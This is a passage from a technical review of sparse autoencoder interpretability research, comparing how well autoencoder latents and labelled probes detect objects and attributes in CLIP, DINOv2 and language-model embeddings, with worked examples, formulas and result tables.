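They trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU autoencoders on these embeddings, with 128 to 4,096 latents. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. The other three kept 32 latents active per image, or 32 on average, because a CUB photograph has about that many attributes. For every annotation, they also trained a logistic regression on the full embedding to estimate the best performance the latents could reach.

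### Matching one latent or several

Klotz and colleagues treat each latent as either active or inactive for an image. The simplest match for an annotation is the latent with the highest F1. This can underrate a dictionary that has one latent for open umbrellas in people's hands and another for parasols, since neither has high recall for umbrellas in general. The team therefore also builds groups of up to three latents and counts a group as active if any of its members is.

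The procedure is greedy. It takes the set of images that carry the label and chooses the latent that fits this set best. It then removes the images that this latent covers, chooses the latent that best fits the remaining ones, and stops early if an addition fails to raise the group's F1. It measures fit with

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R} ,$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary F1. The team recommends $\beta = 0.5$, which gives more weight to precision. In a group joined by OR, later members can add missing recall, but they can't remove a false alarm.

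In this invented example, four of eight images show an umbrella, and 1 means that a latent is active.

| Image | Umbrella? | People outdoors | Open umbrellas | Parasols | Hallways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with an umbrella in the rain | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman with an umbrella on a bridge | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bathers under a parasol | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Folded umbrella by a front door | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
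| Street market | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coats in a hallway | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog on a sofa | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl of fruit | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best single latent for detecting umbrellas is the one for people outdoors, which detects three of the four umbrellas with one false positive. Its F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the open-umbrella latent, 0.40 for the parasol latent and 0.33 for the hallway latent.

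With $\beta = 0.5$, the greedy procedure starts with the open-umbrella latent instead, which scores 0.83 against 0.75 for the people-outdoors latent. The parasol latent best fits the two remaining images, the parasol and the folded umbrella, and the hallway latent then covers the folded umbrella. The group's F1 rises from 0.67 to 0.86 and then to 0.89, although the last step also adds the hallway with coats. Joining the three latents with the highest individual F1 would give only 0.75, because the people-outdoors latent already covers everything the other two cover.

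### Subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder

Larger dictionaries match more annotations by luck. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect with a TopK autoencoder whose weights were still random. Its matching score rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, for both collections and both image models. They therefore subtract it:

$$\Delta\text{Match} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1(y_a, \hat y_a) \;-\; F_{1,\text{untrained}} .$$

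Here $A$ is the number of annotations, $y_a$ marks the images with annotation $a$, and $\hat y_a$ marks those that activate the matching group. (The paper's own formula joins the latents with AND, but its algorithm and text use OR.)

An untrained latent still measures the embedding along a random direction, which may separate beaches from kitchens fairly well. The subtraction therefore removes some real information as well as the effect of chance, leaving the improvement due to training.

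### Removing the umbrella

The latent for people outdoors has a high F1 for umbrellas even though it doesn't encode umbrellas. To expose such cases, Klotz and colleagues used the image generator Flux2 to make pairs of images that differ in one thing. In 2,534 pairs based on COCO, they removed an object and kept the rest of the scene. They did not try to add objects, because a new object often looks implausible in an existing scene, such as a car in place of a table. In 2,933 pairs based on CUB, they changed one attribute of the bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one.

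The editing often failed. Team members reviewed every COCO pair they kept and rejected 36 per cent of those that an automatic classifier had passed, mostly because part of the object was still visible. For CUB, they reviewed only the pairs that the classifier had flagged. About 11 per cent of the unflagged pairs checked later were rejected, so the scores for birds are partly based on faulty pairs.

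For each pair, the team records whether the matching group is active before and after the edit. If $\Delta$ is the average change, from $-1$ (always switches off) to $1$ (always switches on), the score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ covers the latents for the attribute that appears, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ covers those for the attribute that disappears. The score's full name is the targeted attribute perturbation alignment score. COCO pairs have only removals, so their maximum score is 1, compared with 2 for CUB.

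Suppose the umbrella is removed from each of the four umbrella photographs in the example. The latent for people outdoors stays active on the same three photographs, so it scores 0. The greedy group is active on all four before the removal but only on the front-door photograph afterwards, because the hallway latent stays active there, so it scores $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The latent for open umbrellas is active on two before and none afterwards, so it scores $0.5 - 0 = 0.5$.

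That last latent responds only to umbrellas, and it loses half a point because it misses half of them. For removals, the score is the recall on the original images minus the false-alarm rate on the edited ones. A low score can therefore mean either that the latents respond to the surroundings or that they fail to respond to the object.

Klotz and colleagues describe this as a causal test, but the edits change the image, not the model. A good score is evidence that the latents respond to the object itself, though showing that CLIP or DINOv2 uses them would require steering.

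### Groups, probes and dictionary size

Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents for every kind of autoencoder and both image models. Most of the gain came with the first three members. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 latents per group, half of the bird attributes used five or fewer. With ten latents per group, the greedy procedure gave a Matryoshka dictionary of 2,048 latents a corrected score of 0.40 on COCO, compared with 0.16 from simply joining the latents with the highest F1.

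All the autoencoders scored well below the probes on the bird attributes. The embeddings therefore contain much information about these attributes that no small group of latents captures. The size of the gap is less certain, because the plots show the latents' scores after the subtraction, and it is unclear whether the team corrected the probes' scores the same way.

The latents matched COCO's objects better than CUB's attributes. The four images that most activated the latent matched to "giraffe" all showed giraffes, for every matching method and dictionary size tested. The match for "sports ball" was worse, since its top four images all related to tennis and one had no visible ball. In CUB, the latents for orange upper parts responded to orange plumage anywhere on the body. None of the top four images for purple underparts, a rare attribute, showed a bird with that attribute.

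Beyond a certain size, larger dictionaries often responded less well to the edited images, even when their matching scores kept rising. With TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird embeddings, the matching score rose until 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, both scores improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents. Beyond that, the response to edits declined for TopK and BatchTopK, while for JumpReLU it declined at 4,096 latents. The Matryoshka version kept improving until 2,048 but scored lower overall. With DINOv2, the declines were milder, and on birds the largest Matryoshka dictionaries responded best.

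The team concludes that oversized dictionaries are less interpretable and recommends moderate sizes. Latents in a larger dictionary could also be narrower and miss more of the objects, which would lower the score even if they responded only to those objects. Overfitting may also contribute, since CUB's training set has only a few thousand photographs, and for BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders the reconstruction error on new bird images grew with dictionary size. A dictionary of 4,096 latents trained on millions of images might behave differently.

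Neither score can replace the other, because the correlation between them depended on the dataset. Autoencoders that matched the bird annotations better also tended to respond better to edits. On COCO, the correlation was near zero for groups of latents and negative for single latents, so autoencoders whose single latents matched the objects better tended to respond worse when the objects disappeared.

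Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit affects latents for objects or attributes that it should leave unchanged. On average, 12 per cent of the latent groups for untouched objects switched on or off in the COCO pairs, as did 21 per cent of those for untouched attributes in the CUB pairs. They describe these rates as low, but in a bird detector the CUB rate would mean that changing the breast pattern also changes the result for about one in five other attributes. Some of these changes may come from imperfect edits.

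### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting would explain why groups do better than single latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define it with sets. They treat a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A broad latent $\theta$ from a small dictionary splits if a larger dictionary covers the same inputs with several latents that hardly overlap:

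$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r , \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \varnothing .$$

In *feature absorption*, a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead. A latent for birds might be active for sparrows and gulls but not for herons, because herons have their own latent. This can lower the training loss. Suppose $b$ and $h$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $b$ for birds in general and $h$ for what distinguishes herons, and a heron's activation vector is $b + h$. Two latents, one for each direction, reconstruct it with a total activation of 2. A single latent along $(b+h)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs it equally well with an activation of 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the single latent, as does a limit on the number of active latents.

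A labelled probe can give weight to $b$ whether or not $h$ is present, because its loss penalizes wrong answers about birds, not the number of active units.

Combining the heron latent with the bird latent by OR recovers the missed herons without adding false positives if the heron latent responds only to herons. In a test on the language model Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues found that absorbing latents were rarely this specific. The task was to detect the first letter of a word, and about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents began with a different letter. Adding such a latent to a group would restore recall but also add false positives.

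### When one latent would be enough

Zhang and colleagues also work out when a single latent could detect a concept perfectly. Let $C$ be the activation vectors of images with the object and $D$ those of images without it. The convex hull of a set, $\mathrm{Conv}$, is the smallest region without dents that contains it. A single ReLU latent can separate the two sets if and only if

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing ,$$

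where the bar adds the region's boundary. The reason is that a ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so all of $C$ must fit on that side and all of $D$ on the other.

The same condition determines whether a perfect linear probe exists. So if a probe detects buses well and no latent does, a latent that detects them was possible, but training for reconstruction did not produce it.

If the images without the object surround those with it, no single flat boundary can separate the two groups, but several together can enclose the images with the object. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine latents by AND, which requires all of them to be active, whereas Klotz and colleagues use OR. On artificial data with a surrounded concept, F1 rose from 0.41 with one ReLU latent to 0.89 with seven.

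They repeated the test with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on ten ImageNet classes. For tench, a fish, the F1 of one set of ReLU autoencoders rose from 0.45 with one latent to 0.77 with five. When they left tench out of training, combinations of latents learned from the other classes still partly detected it, so several latents together may detect an object that has no latent of its own.

Combining latents with AND did not always help. In very sparse autoencoders, F1 typically fell with each added latent, because different latents covered different parts of the class and few images activated them all. OR suits such latents better, which fits the gains in the bird and COCO tests. A single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15 classes tested (ten of images and five of restaurant reviews), but the team chose each of these latents from many autoencoders. A TopK latent is also active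 only when its value is among the k largest, so the region of inputs that activate it can have several sides, unlike that of a ReLU latent.

### Concepts with several dimensions

Cats can vary in continuous ways, such as the direction they face, and a model might represent this variation with several dimensions. Suppose a cat facing in direction $t$ contributes $(2, \cos t, \sin t)$ to the activation vector, and images without cats contribute nothing. The first coordinate is the same for every cat, so a linear probe can use it to detect all of them.

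When an autoencoder can activate only one latent for each cat, a single latent along the first coordinate leaves a squared error of 1, because it ignores which way the cat faces. Three latents, each pointing towards cats that face a different way, reduce the average error to about 0.34. The loss therefore favours three latents that each respond to a third of the cats, so none has a recall above a third.

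*Block-sparse featurizers* are designed for such concepts. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group the directions of a dictionary into blocks and let whole blocks be active or inactive. If block $g$ has the directions $D_g$ and the coordinates $z_g$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat x = \sum_{g \in S} z_g D_g ,$$

where $S$ contains the few active blocks. In two of the three versions, these are the blocks with the largest length $\lVert z_g \rVert$. The length indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block can indicate which way the cat faces.

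On artificial data made by adding curved shapes such as circles and spheres, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, while the best latent of an ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. In DINOv3, a block used between two and four dimensions on average, even when it had room for 16. InceptionV1 has many well-studied neurons that each respond to curves at certain angles. Autoencoders had divided these curves among still more latents, but a single block covered all the angles.

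Fel and colleagues then looked for the best detector of each ImageNet class. The best block had a higher F1 than the best latent at every sparsity they tried, and the gap grew with block size. The blocks' maps of active patches were also smoother, by a factor of about five with four dimensions per block. This comparison somewhat favours the blocks, because three directions can carry more information about a class than one. A fairer comparison would have used a group of three latents joined by OR, but matching such a group to a class requires labels, while training forms the blocks without them.

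### Objects in pieces across the image

Autoencoders trained on patches can also break up an object within a single photograph, so that the latent for staircases is active on some steps but not others. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the loss, which is computed separately for each patch. Shuffling the patches of a photograph leaves the total loss unchanged, so training does not favor a latent that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

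Their Spatial-SAE divides the latents into two sets. For each patch $i$, the values $s_i$ describe what it shares with its surroundings, and the encoder computes them from the neighbouring patches only. The values $r_i$ describe what is left, such as edges and small objects. Besides the usual terms, the loss contains a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j\ \text{neighbours}} w_{ij}\, \lVert s_i - s_j \rVert^2 ,$$

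where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between two patches. A latent that switches on and off across a staircase now adds to the loss. A corresponding term for $r$ encourages neighbouring patches to differ.

Mencattini and colleagues tested this on DINOv2, using ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlines for every object. For each class, they divided the F1 of the best latent by that of a linear probe. The average ratio rose from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent for TopK autoencoders, and the other three kinds of autoencoder also improved. Reconstruction worsened, mainly for fine detail that changes from one patch to the next.

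The score was still more than a third below the probe's F1, so the treatment of patches explains only part of the gap. It also can't explain the results of Klotz and colleagues, because their autoencoders received one vector per photograph. The method should help most with large things such as floors and staircases. It is less clear whether it helps with small objects such as a small umbrella, since detecting them may depend on local detail from the latents.

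### The monosemanticity score

Annotations are expensive, so several groups have proposed scores that need none. The monosemanticity score of Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, is high if the images that activate a latent resemble each other. For latent $k$,

$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m} .$$

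Here $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from a separate image encoder, and $\tilde a_n$ is the latent's activation for image $n$, rescaled from 0 to 1. Pairs in which both images strongly activate the latent get the most weight.

The team showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People's answers agreed with the score on 82.8 per cent of 1,000 questions. Agreement was close to chance (56.6 per cent) when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, and complete when they differed by more than 0.8.

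The best neuron in each CLIP layer that Pach and colleagues examined scored 0.01, while the best latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00. Part of this gap comes from the rescaling. A latent is zero for most images, so those images drop out of the sum. A neuron's values lie on both sides of zero, so an average image gets a weight of around one half, and the score then mostly measures how similar random images are. A neuron could score close to zero even if the images that activate it most strongly all show parrots, while a latent that is active for only two nearly identical photographs would score almost 1.

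As a basic check, Klotz and colleagues tested whether this score and two others distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one and from random activations. The monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues designed for single latents, hardly differed between the three when averaged over all latents. A score based on predicting attributes from latents failed the test on the birds but passed on COCO. A measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, probably because random projections preserve distances fairly well. The matching score and the response to edits both passed.

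### Predicting activations from a description

Chiaburu and colleagues obtained the low description scores for 27 autoencoders with a procedure they adapted from work on language models. They divide each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a vision-language model writes a caption for each square. A language model receives the captions from five images that strongly activate a latent, with the activation in each square, and describes what they have in common. It then uses this description to predict the activation in each square of ten other images from their captions. Five of these images activate the latent strongly and five are random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

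As a check, the team shuffled the captions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero. They also asked people to do the same task with the images themselves, and kept 16 participants after removing those who gave vague answers. People tended to predict well on the same images as the language model, with a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

This is weak evidence that the score can rank latents. The study covered only two latents, one for branches and one for water, and both had clear themes. The language model also scored higher than the average participant on both (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, and 0.88 against 0.63 for water), so a low score for another latent probably doesn't mean a person would have done better from the same evidence. It might still mean the captions left out what mattered.

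Chiaburu and colleagues compared the description score with other common measures across the 27 autoencoders. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6. One of these correlations contradicted the linear representation hypothesis, because autoencoders with fewer active latents tended to contain at least one pair of nearly parallel directions. The description score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score.

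That last result is weaker than it seems, because the team's version of the monosemanticity score has a different denominator. It divides by the number of image pairs, where Pach and colleagues divide by the total weight. Suppose a latent is fully active for 10 of 1,000 images, silent for the rest, and the ten have similarities of 0.9. The original score is 0.9, but the changed version gives

$$0.9 \times \frac{10 \times 9}{1000 \times 999} \approx 0.00008 .$$

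The changed version therefore gives lower scores to latents that are rarely active. The matching-pursuit autoencoders, which had under 1 per cent of their latents active at a time, got some of the lowest monosemanticity scores in the study but the highest description scores. The warning against relying on a single measure still holds, because the tests on trained and untrained autoencoders support it independently.

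### Latents that match no annotation

A latent that matches no annotation may still be meaningful. For example, CUB's attributes describe only the bird, so none of them could correctly describe the branches latent. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that the annotations omit.

In Zhang and colleagues' framework, the set of inputs that activates a latent is itself a concept, and a latent seems to mix unrelated things only when judged against a particular human vocabulary. If, as Cammarata believes, the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a shape they share, people may have no word for that shape.

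The best evidence that unnamed features can be real comes from Fel and colleagues. They rendered twelve 3D models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. One block in DINOv3 tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, whatever the object was, and another tracked the area in shadow. COCO has no labels for light or shadow, so both blocks would have counted as failures in a comparison with its annotations. The renderer supplied the true amount of light, so they could check the interpretation without human labels.

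Most unmatched latents have no such support. Untrained autoencoders also have latents that match nothing, and calling every activation set a concept would assign meaning to those too. A claim that a latent tracks something unnamed therefore needs its own test, such as varying the supposed property while holding everything else fixed. This matters less to someone looking for buses, because a latent that reliably tracks sunlight may be real and useful but doesn't detect buses. Comparing latents with bus labels is still the direct way to identify the ones that do.

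## Detection accuracy: sparse latents against labelled probes

Anyone with enough labels to identify a latent for buses could also train a probe for buses. Klotz and colleagues found that probes on the full embedding detected bird attributes better than small groups of latents did. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared probes, latents and simpler detectors on three image datasets and three text datasets in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*. They found that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on how it combines the scores of different parts of an image.

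### A few strong patches

A concept direction $v_c$ gives every token (an image patch or a piece of text) the score $v_c \cdot z$, where $z$ is the token's activation vector. To decide whether an image shows a bus, a detector has to turn hundreds of these scores into one answer. Researchers often average them, or use a special summary token instead. Goldberg and colleagues take the highest score and report the concept as present if

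$$\max_i\; v_c \cdot z_i \;\ge\; \tau_c .$$

SuperActivators are the tokens that score above the threshold $\tau_c$. In one photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for people gives the dog fairly high scores, but only the direction for animals gives any score above its threshold.

The maximum patch score can detect an object better than the average. For example, an image might have 256 patches, with background scores that vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An umbrella covers eight patches, two of which score 6 and the others 1. It raises the average by only about 18/256, or 0.07, which is about as much as the average varies between images by chance (0.06). But the maximum is at least 6, well above a threshold of 4 that fewer than 1 per cent of images without an umbrella exceed.

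In Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter vision-language model, linear classifiers reached an F1 of 0.83 on COCO using the maximum patch score and 0.67 using the average. Asking the model in words whether the concept was present gave 0.69. Detection usually worked best with a threshold exceeded by only the top 5 to 10 per cent of patches containing the concept.

That last result follows partly from the rule, because a single background patch above the threshold causes a false alarm. In the umbrella example, if patch scores were independent, a threshold higher than 98 per cent of background patches would give a false alarm in 99 per cent of images without umbrellas. Neighbouring patches have correlated scores in real images, so the rate would be lower, but the threshold must still be high. The improvement over averaging is better evidence that the strongest patches carry the most reliable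 signal.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute these strong patches to attention heads that read a concept's direction and write back to it. In their simplified model, one layer changes the score $s_i$ of token $i$ to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_i s_k}} .$$

High-scoring tokens attend mostly to one another, so their scores rise the most. Suppose one token scores 2, another scores 1 and eight others score 0, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The new scores are 2.97, 1.57 and 0.30. The gap between the top two scores has grown from 1 to about 1.4, and the gap between the bottom two from 1 to about 1.3. After many layers, the differences between the high scores become small again relative to the scores themselves, but real models seem to have too few layers for that to happen.

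The team found such heads for every concept in every model. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, switching them off shrank the gap between the top 5 per cent of tokens and typical ones more than switching off random heads did. This supports the explanation of the scores, but does not test whether the model uses them when it describes an image.

### Five detectors on six collections

The team obtained directions in five ways, two of which use labels. The *linear classifier* is an ordinary probe, and the *mean direction* is the average activation vector of the positive examples, after centring.

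The other three methods produce candidates without labels. One groups the tokens into 1,000 clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a direction. Another trains a linear classifier to recognise each cluster, and the third uses the latents of an existing sparse autoencoder. For each concept, the team scored every candidate on labelled validation data and kept the one with the highest F1. They therefore used labels to choose the "unsupervised" detectors, and also to set the thresholds for all five methods.

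The table gives F1 on test data using the maximum score. The image results are for CLIP and the text results are for Llama 3.2 Vision, except that the text latents come from autoencoders for Gemma, a different language model.

| Collection | Linear classifier | Mean direction | Cluster centre | Cluster classifier | Best SAE latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 0.791 | 0.718 | 0.701 | 0.713 | 0.578 |
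| OpenSurfaces (materials) | 0.557 | 0.546 | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.479 |
| Pascal (objects and parts) | 0.824 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 0.639 | 0.591 | 0.605 | 0.608 | 0.428 |
| El Capitan (software reviews) | 0.696 | 0.525 | 0.682 | 0.679 | 0.631 |
| GoEmotions (Reddit comments) | 0.449 | 0.330 | 0.387 | 0.452 | 0.389 |

The best latent scores 0.21 lower than the linear classifier on COCO and 0.16 lower on Pascal. Training without labels cannot fully explain this gap, because the cluster centres also came from unlabelled data and scored only 0.09 lower than the classifier on COCO.

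The latents had two disadvantages. The only autoencoder used for CLIP covered a single late layer, while the other methods could use the best of six layers for each concept. The clusters also came from each collection's own training images, while the autoencoder was general-purpose. A better-matched autoencoder might have narrowed the gap.

For the latents on images, averaging gave practically the same F1 (0.579 on COCO) as taking the maximum. The team suggests that the sparsity penalty in training reduces the contrast between strong and moderate activations.

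The averages give more weight to common concepts, which are easier to score well on. If a concept is in half of all images, a detector that labels every image positive has an F1 of 0.67. A high average on COCO is therefore weak evidence that a method detects less common concepts, such as umbrellas, well.

### Classifiers that use every latent

A classifier can also use all the latents at once. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet with either the original embeddings or all the latents of an autoencoder. They then tested both kinds of classifier on other images of the same classes, including sketches, artworks and photographs selected because they fool classifiers. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the embeddings and then with the latents.

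| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Artworks | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues' table does not generally support their conclusion that latents improve generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of image. The latents did better than the original embeddings in seven of the 15 comparisons. Averaged over the four unfamiliar collections, accuracy fell from 67.6 per cent with the embeddings to 66.7 with the latents for DINOv2, and from 55.8 to 55.4 for CLIP. The team notes that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original embeddings, and that training the autoencoders on ImageNet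 may have made its classes easier to learn.

A linear classifier can do better on an autoencoder's latents than on the original activations, even though the autoencoder cannot add information about the image. Each latent activates only above a threshold, so a weighted sum of latents can produce a bent boundary in the original activation space, while a linear probe's boundary there is always flat. But the classifier also needs labels, and it may combine thousands of latents to recognise a cat.

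### One latent, five latents and repeated training

A latent for cats is more useful if it reappears when the autoencoder is retrained. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to achieve this by replacing the encoder, which computes all latents in a single step, with a small optimisation problem solved for each activation vector. SpLiCE also solves such a problem, but their method, ConSDL, learns its dictionary instead of building it from words. ConSDL also readjusts the active latents without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and discourages latents that are active together from having nearly parallel directions.

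The team trained dictionaries several times for CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models, then matched the latents between runs. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best of them. The activations of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, which is 13.3 per cent higher than for the best autoencoder. In a CLIP dictionary of 12,288 latents, about 9,000 had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU autoencoder.

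Choi and colleagues used labels from six image datasets to pick the single latent or the five latents that best distinguished each class, and trained probes on those latents. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

| Dictionary | CLIP, one latent | CLIP, five latents | DINOv2, one latent | DINOv2, five latents |
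|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| ConSDL | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

More reproducible latents were not clearly better at recognising objects. One reason may be that ConSDL still splits single objects across several latents. A golden retriever latent in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six latents in a larger one, and these six responded to features such as fur, tails and muzzles. ReLU and TopK dictionaries kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes.

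The best of many latents can also score well by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that some autoencoders with parts frozen at their random starting values did about as well in one-latent probing as fully trained ones. The tests covered concepts such as sentiment, not objects in images, but the result is a reason to compare one-latent scores with those of an untrained dictionary, as Klotz and colleagues did.

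### The test on 113 language tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) is the most systematic comparison of latents and probes, covering 113 yes-or-no text tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The team expected latents to help most when the labels were poor, because if a few latents already correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier restricted to them has much less to learn than one that uses every coordinate.

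Restricting a classifier to sparse latents could help in four situations. When there are few examples, the classifier has fewer ways to fit them by accident. When one class is much rarer than the other, it might need fewer examples of the rare one. When some labels are wrong, it is less able to memorise the errors. When the test data differ from the training data, a latent for the concept itself might keep working where accidental cues fail.

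Kantamneni and colleagues selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best method, first from the standard ones alone and then with the latent classifiers added. If latents are useful, adding these classifiers should improve the results on test data.

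With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked a latent classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding latents brought no meaningful improvement with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when the positive class made up 5 to 95 per cent of the data. In a direct comparison with up to half of the training labels flipped, one latent classifier did no better than logistic regression.

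On eight tasks with altered test data, the latents often did worse. One latent was easy to interpret but covered only part of its concept. It detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) When the team translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase.

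The way a detector combines tokens mattered here too. Classifiers that read only the last token did better with latents on 2.2 per cent of tasks. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the latent classifier used each latent's maximum over the whole text, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The team then gave the probes a way to use the whole text as well:

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}\,(v \cdot x_t) .$$

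The learned vector $q$ determines which tokens count, and $v$ scores them. If $q$ is a large multiple of $v$, the result is close to the maximum token score. With this option available, the latents' share dropped to 8.7 per cent.

A single latent and logistic regression had about the same overall accuracy on a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A panel of three language models judged 25 per cent of the labels to be wrong, and on those sentences the latent agreed with the panel much more often than logistic regression did. The latent must therefore have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

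These findings apply only partly to images. Several of the text tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, don't depend on an obvious single concept, whereas a model may well have a direction for buses. Images also vary in different ways from text, and translating a passage into French is not equivalent to replacing a photograph of a bus with a sketch. Still, the best latents were also less accurate than probes on images, and they showed no consistent gain on unfamiliar ones.

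It is less clear whether latents help when labelled images are scarce, because Goldberg and colleagues left out concepts with few examples and Olson and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet. Fong and Vedaldi's results suggest they might, since the concepts for which a single neuron beat their probe mostly had few training images.

### What a probe may have learned

Probes have an advantage because they are trained to detect the concept the user chooses. Someone who needs to find buses supplies examples of buses, and the probe can combine every coordinate that helps. A probe can also work where no single latent does. In a model of neutrino measurements, a probe predicted one kind of error with an AUC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026).

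But a probe also uses coordinates unrelated to buses if they help it classify the training images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much a probe can rely on such coordinates. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on a ResNet's activations for 50 images that showed the object and 50 that did not. They collected 50 other images that the probe had wrongly classified as showing the object. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative images, so its training set contained no labelled examples of the object.

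The second probe classified 74 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the first and 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets. Much of a probe's accuracy can therefore come from things that merely accompany or resemble the object.

The similarity of 0.62 probably overstates the problem, since the first probe chose the images that trained the second. Some of the mistakes may also show similar objects, such as a cow in place of a horse, and a cow's legs are part of the animal, not the background. The 74 per cent is harder to dismiss. Goldberg and colleagues give an example of background affecting a probe, in which a map for "person" highlighted jars and pans.

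Latents chosen by their F1 scores have the same problem, but people can look at what else activates a latent, which they seldom do for a probe's direction.

A probe may also succeed because it is powerful enough to learn a task that the model never represented. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this using language models. Suppose a probe has to predict whether each word is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two accuracies:

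$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}} .$$

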